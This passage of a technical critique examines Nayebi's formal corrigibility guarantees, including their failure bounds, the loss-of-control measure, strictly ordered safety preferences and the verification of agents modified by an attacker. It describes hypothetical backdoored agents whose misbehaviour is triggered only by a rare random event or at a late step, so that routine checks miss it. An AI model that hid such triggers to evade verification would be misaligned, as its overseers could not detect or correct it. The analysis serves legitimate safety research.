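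*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a forum post that summarises the work, stresses that the probability of failure grows linearly with the errors. This is correct, but the probability also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem's other conditions make this worse. They require a safety margin, which is at most α₄, to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. That sum is more than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. For ten rounds, the errors are then multiplied by more than 435 million, so the limit on the probability is useful only if they are extremely small.

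A separate part of the theorem covers gradual loss of control, which the model measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent never fails in any of the ways above, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of this measure exceeding 0.9 within 100 rounds is at most about 99.6%.

A commenter on the post doubted that strictly ordered preferences can work in practice. If an agent is uncertain about the future, some action will nearly always improve its most important term slightly, so it will never act on the others. To avoid this, the agent would have to look only a short way ahead and be certain about what it sees. Nayebi replied that the safety terms test only a single step. Waiting for approval, for example, fully satisfies the most important term, whatever happens later. The commenter accepted that this works mathematically but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that is so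 short-sighted about safety. The condition that γ must be below 1/9 supports the commenter's doubt, because it makes the agent short-sighted about everything, including its task.

Nayebi also asks whether anyone can verify an agent after an attacker has modified it. With no limit on time, this is undecidable, because an agent could run any program and misbehave only if the program stops.

Nayebi claims that if an agent is limited to H steps, a randomised algorithm can check in polynomial time that it has no chance of misbehaving. This is easy if the agent and its environment are deterministic, since we can run them for H steps and watch. If either is random, the claim is too strong. Suppose an agent sets the 100 variables of a 3SAT formula at random and misbehaves exactly when they satisfy it. If only one assignment does, the probability of misbehaviour is about one in 10³⁰. Test runs could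 show that misbehaviour is rare, but no realistic number of them would show whether it is possible. A fast algorithm that could always tell whether the probability is zero could also solve 3SAT quickly.

The post recommends verifying a short horizon and then repeating the check. This takes less computation than ruling out every plan, because it follows what one agent does instead of everything its actions allow, but anyone who retrains or modifies the agent has to start the checks again. Repeating the check also avoids the weakness of a cap that resets with each run. If the valve opens at flip 512 and each check covers the next 50 flips, the first ten checks pass and the eleventh finds the problem before the agent acts, provided the checker knows the current positions of the switches.
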